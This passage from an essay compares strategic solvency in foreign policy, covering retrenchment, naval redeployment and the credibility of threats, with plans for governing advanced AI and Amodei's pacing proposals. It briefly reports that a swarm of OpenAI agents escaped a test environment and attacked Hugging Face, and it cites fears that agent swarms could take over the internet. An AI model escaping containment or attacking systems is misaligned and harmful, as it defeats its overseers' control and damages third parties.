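| Cut forces by 2 units and keep every promise | 7 | 12 | Gap of 5 |

Leaving a region closes the gap between commitments and means only if the government can accept what happens there afterward. The United States withdrew its troops from Iraq in 2011, but as Brands and Edelman point out, Iraq could not withstand the Islamic State on its own, and American forces returned in 2014.

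Shifting a burden to an ally works only if the ally has the necessary forces and will use them. If the ally has only promised to buy those forces, it can't take on the burden until they arrive. A settlement with a rival can free more power than either of the other policies, but the rival can end it.

Cutting forces without cutting commitments saves money but widens the gap between commitments and the means to meet them. Britain did this under the Ten Year Rule. In *Sustainable Security*, Suri and Valentino (2016) similarly criticize the across-the-board American budget cuts of 2013, which reduced the Pentagon's funds but left its inherited obligations in place.

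### Eighteen declining powers

MacDonald and Parent ranked the great powers by their share of world production. They counted a case of "acute relative decline" whenever a power lost a place in the ranking and did not regain it for at least five years. This gave them 18 cases since 1870. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their own summary of the article, gives the results:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
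|---|---|---|
| The state retrenched | 11–15 of 18 | 61–83% |
| It retrenched and regained its rank | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| It regained its rank without retrenching | none | 0% |
| War broke out near the change in rank | 1–4 of 18 | 6–22% |

States that declined faster retrenched more, and democracies were about as likely to retrench as other governments. Declining powers were 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state.

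Declining powers have cut their armed forces less than the word "retrenchment" suggests. Over five years, they reduced their military personnel by 0.8 percent on average, while other great powers increased theirs by 2.1 percent. Military spending rose in both groups, by 2.2 percent in the declining powers and 8.4 percent in the others. Powers in steep decline signed 3.6 new alliance agreements on average, about twice the usual number, which can spread the burden of defense but may also give them more countries to defend.

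These figures don't show whether commitments fell by more than means did. A state that shrank its army but kept all its commitments would appear to be retrenching, even though the gap between its commitments and its means had grown.

The number of cases is also very small, and only three states clearly failed to retrench. If retrenchment made no difference and the six recoveries were distributed at random among the 18 states, there would still be a 27 percent chance that none of those three recovered.

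The four doubtful cases, which account for the difference between 11 and 15 retrenching states, could change the result a good deal. If those four states did not retrench and none of them recovered, then 6 of the 11 retrenching states recovered and none of the other 7 did, which would happen by chance only 2.5 percent of the time. If the four did not retrench but all recovered, then 2 of the 11 retrenching states recovered, compared with 4 of the other 7.

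Economic rank is also an odd measure of a foreign policy's success. A state can regain its rank because the country above it does badly. Lower defense spending probably adds only a little to growth, so retrenchment alone could restore a state's rank only if its rival was slightly ahead.

### What the ranking leaves out

*Twilight of the Titans* (MacDonald and Parent, 2018), the book based on the article, covers fewer cases, 16 in all. They include both leading and middling powers, as a review in Defense One (2018) noted. A country that falls from first place may have commitments around the world, which is seldom true of one that falls from fifth to sixth.

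In *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), the historian Philip Zelikow objected to how MacDonald and Parent chose their cases. By their measure, neither the United States nor China had ever declined. Zelikow pointed out that this leaves out America in the 1970s and China during the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. He would have counted the times when a country seriously debated its own decline, since governments act on what they believe about their power. MacDonald and Parent had already answered a similar criticism in *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues 2012), an exchange of letters about their article. They replied that production is an objective measure, and that the alternatives can't be applied across countries and periods.

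Zelikow accepted their general argument and thought a larger set of cases would support it. But his own Chinese examples fit it only partly. During the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution, it retrenched and sought better relations with the United States.

He also saw a danger in successful retrenchment. After losing a war to Japan in 1905, Russia gave up some of its ambitions in East Asia, settled its rivalry with Britain and strengthened its alliance with France. Its economy and army revived quickly. Russian leaders, who had backed down in one Balkan crisis after another, then felt strong enough to stand firm in 1914. The revival also frightened Germany, whose chancellor talked about Russia's growing military power the night after he promised to support Austria-Hungary. Counting only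 the wars near the moment of decline leaves out any war that follows the recovery.

States may also retrench mainly when it is safe. If so, their good record is partly due to that safety, and a state with dangerous neighbors could not expect the same results. Kyle Haynes, one of the critics from 2012, later developed a similar theory, arguing that a declining state should start withdrawing earlier where a compatible successor is willing and able to uphold the regional order. Parent, in *Retrenchment and Regional Tradeoffs*, doubted some of the details but called the work "real progress".

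The study is good evidence that declining powers retrench quite often and that war does not usually follow immediately, but much weaker evidence that retrenchment restores their rank.

### Fisher brings the fleet home

MacDonald and Parent's book places Britain's decline at two dates, the second of which is 1908. Britain began its best-known retrenchment four years before that, in 1904. Ministers were reacting to growing rival navies and rising costs, which fits Zelikow's view that governments respond to perceived decline.

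Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, that October. Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the navy, wanted him to cut costs and make the fleet more lethal, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *A Lesson in Force Design on a Tight Budget from Jackie Fisher*. Fisher retired obsolete ships and used some of their sailors as nucleus crews, small permanent crews that kept reserve ships ready for war. Naval spending fell from about £37 million in 1904–05 to under £32 million three years later.

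He also rearranged the squadrons. The Spectator (1904) reported in December that the South Atlantic Squadron would disappear and the North American Squadron would become a cruiser squadron headquartered at Devonport, in England. The China, Australia and East Indies stations would remain. Battleships from the Mediterranean strengthened the fleets nearer home.

Diplomacy made this less risky. An alliance with Japan in 1902 had added to Britain's means in the Pacific, and a settlement of colonial disputes with France in April 1904 had removed a likely enemy. Even so, Britain kept five battleships in Chinese waters until 1905, when Japan destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima. Fisher could then bring the battleships home because Russia no longer had a fleet for them to fight.

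Historians disagree about Fisher's purpose. In the traditional account, he was concentrating naval forces against Germany. Revisionists think he was still preparing to fight France and Russia and mainly wanted to control costs. As the historian Keith McLay describes their view, Fisher planned to use torpedo boats and submarines to prevent an invasion while fast battlecruisers operated overseas. If they are right, he meant to protect distant seas at lower cost rather than leave them to others.

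The First World War tested both parts of the arrangement. On November 1, 1914, a German squadron that had crossed the Pacific sank two British cruisers off Chile, killing about 1,600 men. Fisher sent two battlecruisers from home waters to reinforce the region, and on December 8, more than five weeks after the defeat, they destroyed most of the German squadron near the Falkland Islands.

Relying on France also created a new commitment. In 1912, after Fisher had retired, Britain moved more battleships out of the Mediterranean, and France moved its Atlantic battleships there. The two governments agreed in writing that this did not oblige either to fight. But France's northern coast was now open to the German navy, and on August 2, 1914, the British Cabinet promised to protect it. Reducing the British fleet's duties in the Mediterranean had made it harder for Britain to stay out of a war between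 France and Germany.

Japan was a dependable ally in the Pacific during the First World War and used the war to take Germany's islands north of the equator. Britain's position in the region became much worse after it let the alliance lapse. Fisher's redeployment had made its defense there depend on Japanese goodwill, but it did not cause the fall of Singapore, since later governments had twenty years to find other ships or allies.

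The concentration gave Britain the stronger fleet in the North Sea in 1914, and Britain kept that advantage throughout the war. But the concentration did not restore Britain's economic rank. By 1913 Germany made more manufactured goods than Britain.

### Retreat, buildup or consolidation?

Advocates of restraint want the United States to reduce its commitments. Suri and Valentino argued that the country might have too many commitments but did not spend too little on its forces, and that no budget it could sustain would protect every commitment at once. In *Pull Back* (2013), the political scientist Barry Posen proposed bringing many troops home, leaving allies to provide for their own security, and keeping a smaller force that would fight only when it had to. Because a smaller force can meet fewer commitments, his plan closes the gap between commitments and means only if it cuts commitments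 by more than it cuts forces.

The historian Stephen Wertheim (2026) goes further, calling global primacy "an engine for generating security problems" that have little to do with American interests but that the United States must then solve. If he is right, a buildup meant to close the gap between commitments and means will help to reopen it.

Brands and Edelman answer that retrenchment works best when a friendly power can take over. Britain could hand responsibilities to Japan and the United States. Today, China and Russia are the most likely to gain from an American withdrawal. Some of their neighbors might fail to arm in time because each waits for the others, and some might seek safety by siding with the stronger power. Either outcome would strengthen America's opponents, as NSC-68 warned in 1950.

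MacDonald and Parent were more hopeful in 2011, when they thought India and Japan could take over some American responsibilities in Asia. Brands and Edelman reply that Japan and the main European allies have worse long-term economic and demographic problems than the United States. That is a fair objection to expecting any one of them to replace the United States. But an ally needs far less power to defend only itself than it would to police a whole region.

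The two sides also interpret Iraq differently. Brands and Edelman argue that the US withdrawal in 2011 encouraged sectarian government and the decay of the Iraqi army. Someone who shares Wertheim's view would start with the 2003 invasion, which made the United States responsible for Iraq's security. Both can be right, since dropping a commitment may do harm even if taking it on was a mistake.

Their preferred buildup would raise defense spending by about 50 percent after inflation, as Carter and Reagan did. One plan they discussed would add $430 billion over five years. They thought the economy could afford this, but new forces take years to build, and in the meantime the country would still have too few to meet its existing commitments.

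A. Wess Mitchell, a State Department official in Trump's first administration, makes the same point about time. *A Grand Strategy of Consolidation* (Mitchell 2026) proposes a third course, in which a country temporarily concentrates on its most important interests while it rebuilds its industry, finances and alliances. Mitchell says this differs from retrenchment because the country believes it is still strong but badly managed, whereas a country that retrenches gives things up because it believes its strength is too depleted to hold its old position. His main model is Fisher, along with the Roman emperor Hadrian, who gave up his predecessor's conquests and fortified the frontier.

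Mitchell wants the United States to prioritize China and the Western Hemisphere, reach limited settlements with Beijing and Moscow, and have European allies defend Europe with American nuclear backing. He thinks the second Trump administration has made a good start. Much of this resembles MacDonald and Parent's 2011 recommendation to put Asia ahead of Europe and the Middle East and shift burdens to allies. By their definition, the cuts in Europe would be retrenchment whatever the government believed about its own strength.

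They differ from Mitchell mainly on the budget. They saw ample room to cut American defense spending, whereas Mitchell counts the administration's request for a 50 percent increase as part of consolidation. He combines fewer tasks abroad with a buildup as large in percentage terms as the one Brands and Edelman wanted. He rejects a force able to fight two or more wars at once because it would require immense borrowing, but a 50 percent increase would also be hard to pay for without borrowing.

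His distinction is also hard to apply in advance. He says consolidation needs enough underlying strength, leaders who can force through unpopular choices, and time without a major war. He counts interwar Britain as a failure because its burdens far exceeded its resources. But Inskip and his colleagues also hoped that a shorter list of priorities would let Britain recover its strength, and in 1937 they could not know how many enemies it would have to fight or when.

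Mitchell admits that China might attack Taiwan before the United States has rebuilt its forces, or that Russia might move before Europe has replaced American forces with its own. He writes that both dangers grow the longer the war with Iran lasts. He thought a short war could help by weakening one of America's adversaries, but that a war lasting months would undermine the strategy. The war dragged on and drew American weapons into the Middle East, where Mitchell wanted the United States to do less.

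## What does an unenforceable threat or promise cost?

A government that doesn't want to cut its commitments or pay for them can keep announcing them and hope that nobody tests them. A speech costs almost nothing, and if it keeps an enemy away, the government gets the benefit of forces it never bought. Few people find out that the forces were missing.

### When a bluff pays

Suppose a bluff gains a government 10 units if nobody tests it and loses 40 if somebody does. If p is the chance of a test, the expected result is

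10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p

The expected value of bluffing is positive only if p, the chance of a test, is below 0.2. For any gain G and loss L, the limit is G / (G + L).

The calculation assumes that the government loses nothing by staying silent. If the government instead expects to lose 5 units, because an enemy would then take what it wants, bluffing is the better choice as long as the chance that the enemy tests the bluff is below 30 percent.

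A promise can also be tested for as long as it stands. If the chance of a test is 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one test within five years is about 23 percent. A bluff worth risking in a single crisis may therefore be a bad lasting policy, unless the gain also grows over time.

Suppose an opponent would gain 10 by exposing a bluff but lose 30 by provoking a real response. It should test the threat only if it thinks the chance of a bluff is above three in four. An opponent facing strong forces nearby might put that chance at one in ten. An opponent that can see no help will arrive, as Germany could when Britain guaranteed Poland, has much less reason to hold back. Governments whose commitments most exceed their means are therefore the most tempted to bluff but the least likely to succeed, unless they can hide the shortfall.

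The loss of 40 is the hardest number to estimate. After a bluff is exposed, a government's allies might trust it less, its other enemies might fear it less, and its voters might support it less. If the loss is only 10, bluffing is worthwhile until the chance of exposure reaches one in two. Much of the research on credibility is in effect a dispute about the size of this loss.

### The Syrian red line

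In July 2012, more than a year into Syria's civil war, a Syrian foreign ministry spokesman made remarks that many took as the first confirmation that the country had chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. On August 20, President Barack Obama told reporters that seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" would be "a red line for us" and would change his "calculus", according to remarks reproduced by the Atlantic Council.

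In his warning to Syria, Obama did not say how many weapons would count or how he would respond. But the Los Angeles Times' *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (2012) described the warning as a red line for American military intervention, and most people understood it that way.

The Syrian military tested the line with small chemical attacks before a large attack took place. Harvey and Mitton (2016), in *Fighting for Credibility*, count 11 to which the United States had not responded. On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus. The American government estimated that they killed more than 1,400 people, including over 400 children, though other counts were lower.

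Obama prepared to strike, but on August 29 the House of Commons rejected the British government's motion on military action by 285 votes to 272, which meant his closest ally would not take part. Two days later he announced that he had decided to attack but would first ask Congress for authorization. In early September, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a limited operation of 60 days, with a possible extension of 30, but neither the full Senate nor the House ever voted. Obama also denied that he had set a red line and said the world had set it. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, published this denial alongside his words from the year before.

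On September 9 a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether President Bashar al-Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week. Russia, Assad's main backer, took up the idea, and within days it had agreed on a plan with the United States. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals. The last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014.

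Harvey and Mitton consider this a success for coercion. Obama had kept warships in the eastern Mediterranean while he sought the vote, and they argue that Assad and Vladimir Putin thought an air campaign too dangerous to risk, even though Kerry had called the planned strike "unbelievably small". They also believe that American attacks on Iraq between 1991 and 2003 made the threat more credible.

The agreement removed most of the chemicals from Syria, which a strike could not have done. Bombing might have punished Assad, but it would have left most of them in place, and the Pentagon had reportedly estimated that seizing them would take more than 75,000 troops. However, Harvey and Mitton infer Assad's reasons from what he did. He may also have decided that giving up most of his sarin was worthwhile if it left him free to continue the war with other weapons.

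Critics thought the United States had lost credibility. Congressman Peter King, whom E-International Relations quoted in 2013, complained that Obama had failed to "back up his own words". The political analyst Ian Bremmer later claimed that the episode had made Israel and Saudi Arabia doubt American commitments. The American Conservative replied that Bremmer himself thought not attacking had been the best of the bad options, but even the best option can damage credibility. However, the Saudis were already unhappy that Washington had abandoned Hosni Mubarak of Egypt in 2011, so it is hard to say how much of their doubt came from Syria.

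The chemical attacks continued. International investigators blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, which undermines Harvey and Mitton's 2016 statement that Syria was still complying. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, which showed that Assad had kept or remade some of his nerve agent. President Donald Trump responded by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, and the United States struck again, this time with Britain and France.

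The 2013 threat helped remove most of Syria's large chemical arsenal but did not stop the country from using chemical weapons. Trump's strike in 2017 did not prevent the attack on Douma either, so carrying out the threat in 2013 might not have stopped later chemical attacks.

### Do opponents remember?

Governments have accepted heavy losses to protect their reputations. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) cites a 1965 Defense Department memo that attributed 70 percent of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation. If the memo was wrong about how reputations work, that part of the case was weak.

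The political scientist Daryl Press thinks such sacrifices are wasted. In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), he found that German leaders in the crises of the 1930s believed British and French threats when the military balance favored the Allies and dismissed them once it had shifted toward Germany. The National Interest's *American 'Credibility'* cites his finding that assessments of the military balance drove much of the reasoning of Hitler and his officers. It contrasts this with Hitler's 1939 remark that his enemies were "worms" whom he had seen at Munich, which sounds like a judgment from past behavior.

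Press's 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, had already used British and American archives to study the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down, yet officials in London and Washington took its threats increasingly seriously because Soviet power was growing. The same officials worried constantly about their own reputations. Press later wrote that leaders guard their own record of keeping commitments but pay no attention to their adversaries' records (quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*).

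In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer reached a similar conclusion from psychology and three crises before the First World War. People tend to attribute behavior they dislike to the other person's character and behavior they like to circumstances. When a state backs down, its adversary is pleased and attributes the retreat to circumstances, so the state doesn't get a reputation for weakness.

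Mercer's argument is less reassuring about allies, because a state's partners will see its failure to help as unwelcome and attribute it to character. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, points out that by this logic a protector can get a reputation among its allies for weak resolve but never for strong resolve. An empty promise may therefore do more harm than an empty threat.

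Allies do not always want firmness. In 1950 Dean Acheson was certain that American credibility was at stake in Korea, according to an article by Mercer quoted in Appel (2013), *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*. The French worried mainly that American resolve would start a major war over a place of little strategic value, according to another extract in The American Conservative's *The Cult of "Credibility"*.

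Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the question statistically in 2015, using records of 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other. They gave a country a bad record when it gave way without using force, and assumed the effect would fade over ten years.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
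|---|---|
| Gave way last year, compared with not in ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country gets into | More than twice as high |
| The same, counting only challengers that were not the earlier opponent | About 60% higher |
| Gave way over territory, new challenge over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory in ten years, compared with one last year | 50% higher |

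Replacing the leader who gave way made no clear difference. Challenges between any two countries are rare, so even a doubled risk is usually small in a given year.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also explained why Press might have missed the effect. Leaders judge how much another country cares about an issue from its past behavior, and they do so before a crisis begins. In 1982 Argentina's leaders expected Britain not to fight for the Falkland Islands because it had settled other colonial disputes without fighting. They had reached this conclusion before they invaded, so a historian who read only the records of the crisis would find little sign of it. Britain then sent a fleet and retook the islands, which shows that a bad reputation can bring on a challenge even when it is a poor guide to what the country will do.

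Harvey and Mitton add that Press and Mercer tested too simple a theory, in which only past behavior matters. They also doubt that we can learn much about American threats against a much smaller state from a few crises between great powers.

A reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks agreed that America's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The statistics partly support this. The effect of giving way was weaker among countries that had only watched, and giving way over other issues had no clear effect on challenges over territory. An exposed bluff probably does the most damage in later disputes with the same opponent over the same kind of issue, so protecting American credibility over Berlin was a poor reason to fight in Vietnam.

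### The price at home

Voters may also punish a leader for an empty threat. James Fearon built a theory on this idea in his 1994 article *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. He modeled a crisis as a contest in which each leader decides from moment to moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. In the model, the penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. Fearon called this penalty "audience costs".

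Audience costs can make a threat more believable in two ways. A leader who doesn't mean to fight has reason to avoid a threat that would be politically damaging to abandon, so making one is evidence of resolve. And once a leader has made a public threat, the damage from backing down may be so great that fighting becomes the better option, even if it wasn't at the start. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most because their leaders answer to voters. But if both sides commit themselves to fighting before either learns how determined the other is, they may end up in a war neither wanted.

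The damage from an empty threat is hard to observe, because leaders who expect it to be severe will avoid making one. Michael Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, addressed this problem by running experiments within opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In some versions the American president stayed out, and in others he threatened to use force and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. It was higher still if the president had escalated further before backing down.

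Robert Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the political penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. A president who loses 16 points by retreating might lose more by fighting. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* notes that survey respondents dislike inconsistent politicians in general, so their answers may be weak evidence about foreign policy. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if voters care about consistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. By that reasoning, Obama, who had campaigned on ending wars, risked a penalty in 2013 whether or not he attacked Syria.

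Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They gave four reasons:

- Leaders usually keep their threats vague, so that they can escape from them.
- Voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches what the leader said.
- Voters who care about national honor do so whether or not the leader has made a threat.
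- Authoritarian rulers often don't understand how democratic leaders might be punished, so the prospect doesn't impress them.

Snyder and Borghard's clearest case was the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain issued an ultimatum to Egypt and the public did not punish the government for later backing down. In the Iran hostage crisis, which began in 1979, Americans did punish President Carter. But when the public already wants tough action, it may be angry at a weak policy whether or not the leader broke a threat. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which voters who had opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

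In Syria, Obama's vague wording protected him less than Snyder and Borghard would expect, since critics treated it as a firm promise. Their argument that voters care more about the policy itself than about whether a leader keeps his word fits the case better. Polls in September 2013 showed that most Americans opposed the strikes, so Obama had little to fear from voters for calling them off.

### Lack of means and lack of will

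The United States had ships and missiles ready to attack Syria in 2013, but it lacked the will, or perhaps the legal authority, if Obama really needed the congressional vote he had asked for. Trump ordered the 2017 strike on Syria without a vote. In 1939, Britain had the will to declare war on Germany over Poland but not the means to save Poland.

Press found that opponents judge a threat by a government's present power and interests rather than its record of keeping promises. This is somewhat reassuring for a government that could have acted and chose not to, but not for one that lacks the means. Its opponents will see that the forces are missing, even if it has never broken a promise. The shortage also weakens every other commitment that depends on the same forces, whereas Obama's reluctance to bomb Syria was weak evidence of whether he would defend Japan.

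Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results are harder to apply, because they counted countries that gave way without separating those too weak to stand firm from those unwilling to. A weak country may give way and then face another challenge simply because it is still weak. Their main control for relative power measures how unequal two countries are, but not which is stronger. Giving way still predicted further challenges when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, but that comparison accounts only for lasting weakness, not for a recent loss of strength.

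A broken promise may also mean different things to different allies. LeVeck and Narang (2017) theorize in *How International Reputation Matters* that past violations help predict an ally's reliability only in some circumstances. If a country broke its promise because it had no ships, new ships should restore much of its credibility, as growing power did for the Soviet Union, but they won't reassure anyone if it already had ships and kept them in port. Outsiders often can't tell whether a government that abandoned an ally, or an AI company that withdrew a safety pledge, lacked the means or the will, and an actor that was merely unwilling has good reason to claim it was unable.

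Audience costs can only affect a government's will to fight. Fear of angry voters may push a reluctant government into war, but it can't provide an army. If a government lacks the means to fight, a loud public threat makes retreat more politically damaging without improving its chances in a war.

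## How does the solvency test apply to plans for advanced AI?

Many plans for governing advanced AI or making it safe come from people who lack the means to carry them out. Chamberlain had an army when he guaranteed Poland, although it could not get there. Researchers, think tanks and company executives recommend laws, inspections and treaties that only others could deliver, and they write for those others. For example, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, addresses its proposals mainly to the US federal government.

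The basic comparison carries over from foreign policy, along with the need for a reserve and the problems of simultaneity and undependable allies.

But a recommendation commits nobody until somebody adopts it, and its author may lose very little if it fails. The test should therefore be whether the plan would be solvent for the actor who is supposed to carry it out.

A country needs more resources to meet its commitments when a rival arms, whereas overseeing AI takes more resources largely because AI systems become more capable. The companies building these systems can influence that. Building more slowly reduces C in the solvency formula.

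### Three questions about each means

For each means that a plan requires, a reader can ask:

- Does it exist?
- Does the actor who is supposed to use it actually hold it?
- Can it be ready in time?

A plan might rely on a government agency to stop dangerous training runs. Governments already license medicines and aircraft, so they have this general kind of capacity, but a medicines regulator has no authority over AI training. Before an agency could do the job, a legislature would have to give it that authority, fund it, and let it hire staff.

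The agency would also need people who know how to train and test frontier models, but most of them work for the companies it would oversee. It could hire them away, rely on outside nonprofits or ask the companies for help. Hiring takes time, and relying on the companies gives them influence over their own inspection.

Compute is the easiest of the four to count, and there is clearly a lot of it. A company can switch its own chips from building new models to testing them almost immediately. A government has a much harder time limiting how others use chips, because it must first find out where the chips are and what they are running. A plan to control compute therefore also requires state capacity.

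A coalition lasts only as long as its members want it to, and no single actor controls it. Plans for advanced AI often rely on "the leading labs" or "democratic governments" as if each were one actor with one set of interests. Lippmann made a similar mistake in 1943 when he counted on Russia as a permanent ally.

The remedy depends on which question the plan fails. If the means doesn't exist, somebody has to create it. If the wrong actor holds it, the planner has to persuade or compel that actor. If it will arrive late, the planner can start earlier or try to slow the growth of the requirement.

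### A requirement that keeps growing

The bomber force that Britain's Air Ministry proposed in the 1930s would have been ready about three years after the German force it was meant to match. AI planners face the same problem on a shorter timescale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in May 2026 that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months. Anthropic gave roughly the same figure in June.

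If L₀ is the length today, the length after t months is

L = L₀ × 2^(t/4)

Suppose a government takes three years to pass a law, fund an agency and staff it. At one doubling every four months, the length of the tasks AI systems can do would double nine times in that period, growing 512-fold. An agency designed to oversee systems that can do an hour's work would open when systems can do about three months of full-time work.

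The agency would not necessarily need 512 times the staff, because checking whether a company has filed its reports takes about the same amount of work however capable its models are. The trend may also slow, and it is based mostly on software and cybersecurity tasks. But even if each doubling took eight months, task length would still grow about 23 times in three years, so an agency built to today's requirement would probably be out of date when it opened.

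Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained about the same mismatch in June in his own essay, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

### How requirements compound

In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal program that in 1966 promised Oakland, California, about $23 million for public works and business loans to create some 3,000 jobs. The money was available and nearly everyone supported the aim, but three years later Oakland had few of the jobs. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the program needed. Even if each had a 99 percent chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 would be slightly under half.

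An AI plan might have seven requirements: a law, a budget, a staff, access to the models, tests that work, cooperation from rival companies and the consent of another state. If each has an 80 percent chance of being met, and the chances are independent, the chance of meeting all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent. The result changes a great deal under other assumptions.

| Assumption about the seven requirements | Chance of meeting all seven |
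|---|---|
| Independent, 80% each | 21% |
| Independent, 95% each | 70% |
| Independent, 80% each, with a second equally good try at any that fail | 75% |
| 98% each if the public is alarmed and 62% each if it isn't, with even odds of alarm | 45% |
| 80% each, but all succeed or fail together | 80% |

The political scientist Elinor Bowen pointed out in 1982 that people can try again after a refusal, so the original calculation is too pessimistic. Requirements are also correlated. A serious accident might make a law, a budget and cooperation between companies all more likely. Meeting one requirement can also make another harder to meet, for example if the agency and the companies are trying to hire the same few experts.

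Many plans also have fallbacks, and some are worth carrying out in part. The 80 percent figures are invented, so 21 percent is not a forecast for any real plan. The calculation is most useful as a warning to someone who has judged each step likely to succeed and concluded that the whole plan is too.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without halting progress. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators permanent access, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and limits, and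 that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Giving outside evaluators access required only one company's consent and outsiders able to do the work. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. By October 15, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly.

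Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access on the day the essay came out. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that the companies were not delivering full employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Even though each company could grant access without the others, the obstacles became clear only when they tried.

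Coordination requires rivals' cooperation and legal protection. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). But Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. A company that withheld a model could still use it to build the next one, which was one of Amodei's two worries.

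AI companies lacked legal protection for an agreement to slow development together. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that do nothing but restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that if a court put a pacing agreement in this category, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. Courts would treat companies more favorably if they jointly funded safety research and each set its own timetable, but such an agreement wouldn't oblige any of them to slow down.

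Amodei asked the government to mediate or to waive the antitrust rules. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel. The plan therefore depended on means that some politicians did not want to provide.

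By the end of November the two leading companies were proposing different arrangements. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI called for shared standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. It wanted to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen if a company broke the limits. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures.

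Amodei instead asked for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, except for safety work, and would give regulators the power to block training. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he did not want to rely on self-regulation because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

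Anthropic did some of this alone. It delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model, and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days suggests that a company is willing to do much less without a law that binds its competitors. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", but six weeks is between a ninth and a seventeenth of that, and it delays only one company.

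Global cooperation requires states, above all China. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. The restrictions may give Washington leverage, but it would be asking for help from a government it is trying to keep behind. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is a start, but far short of an agreement to slow down, which both sides would also have to verify and enforce.

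Amodei worried in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, which puts the deadline between March and September 2027. Anthropic had its first evaluators in place about a month after he wrote. The other two steps would need Congress or the antitrust authorities, and then Beijing, to move much faster than they usually do.

### Can a plan create its own means?

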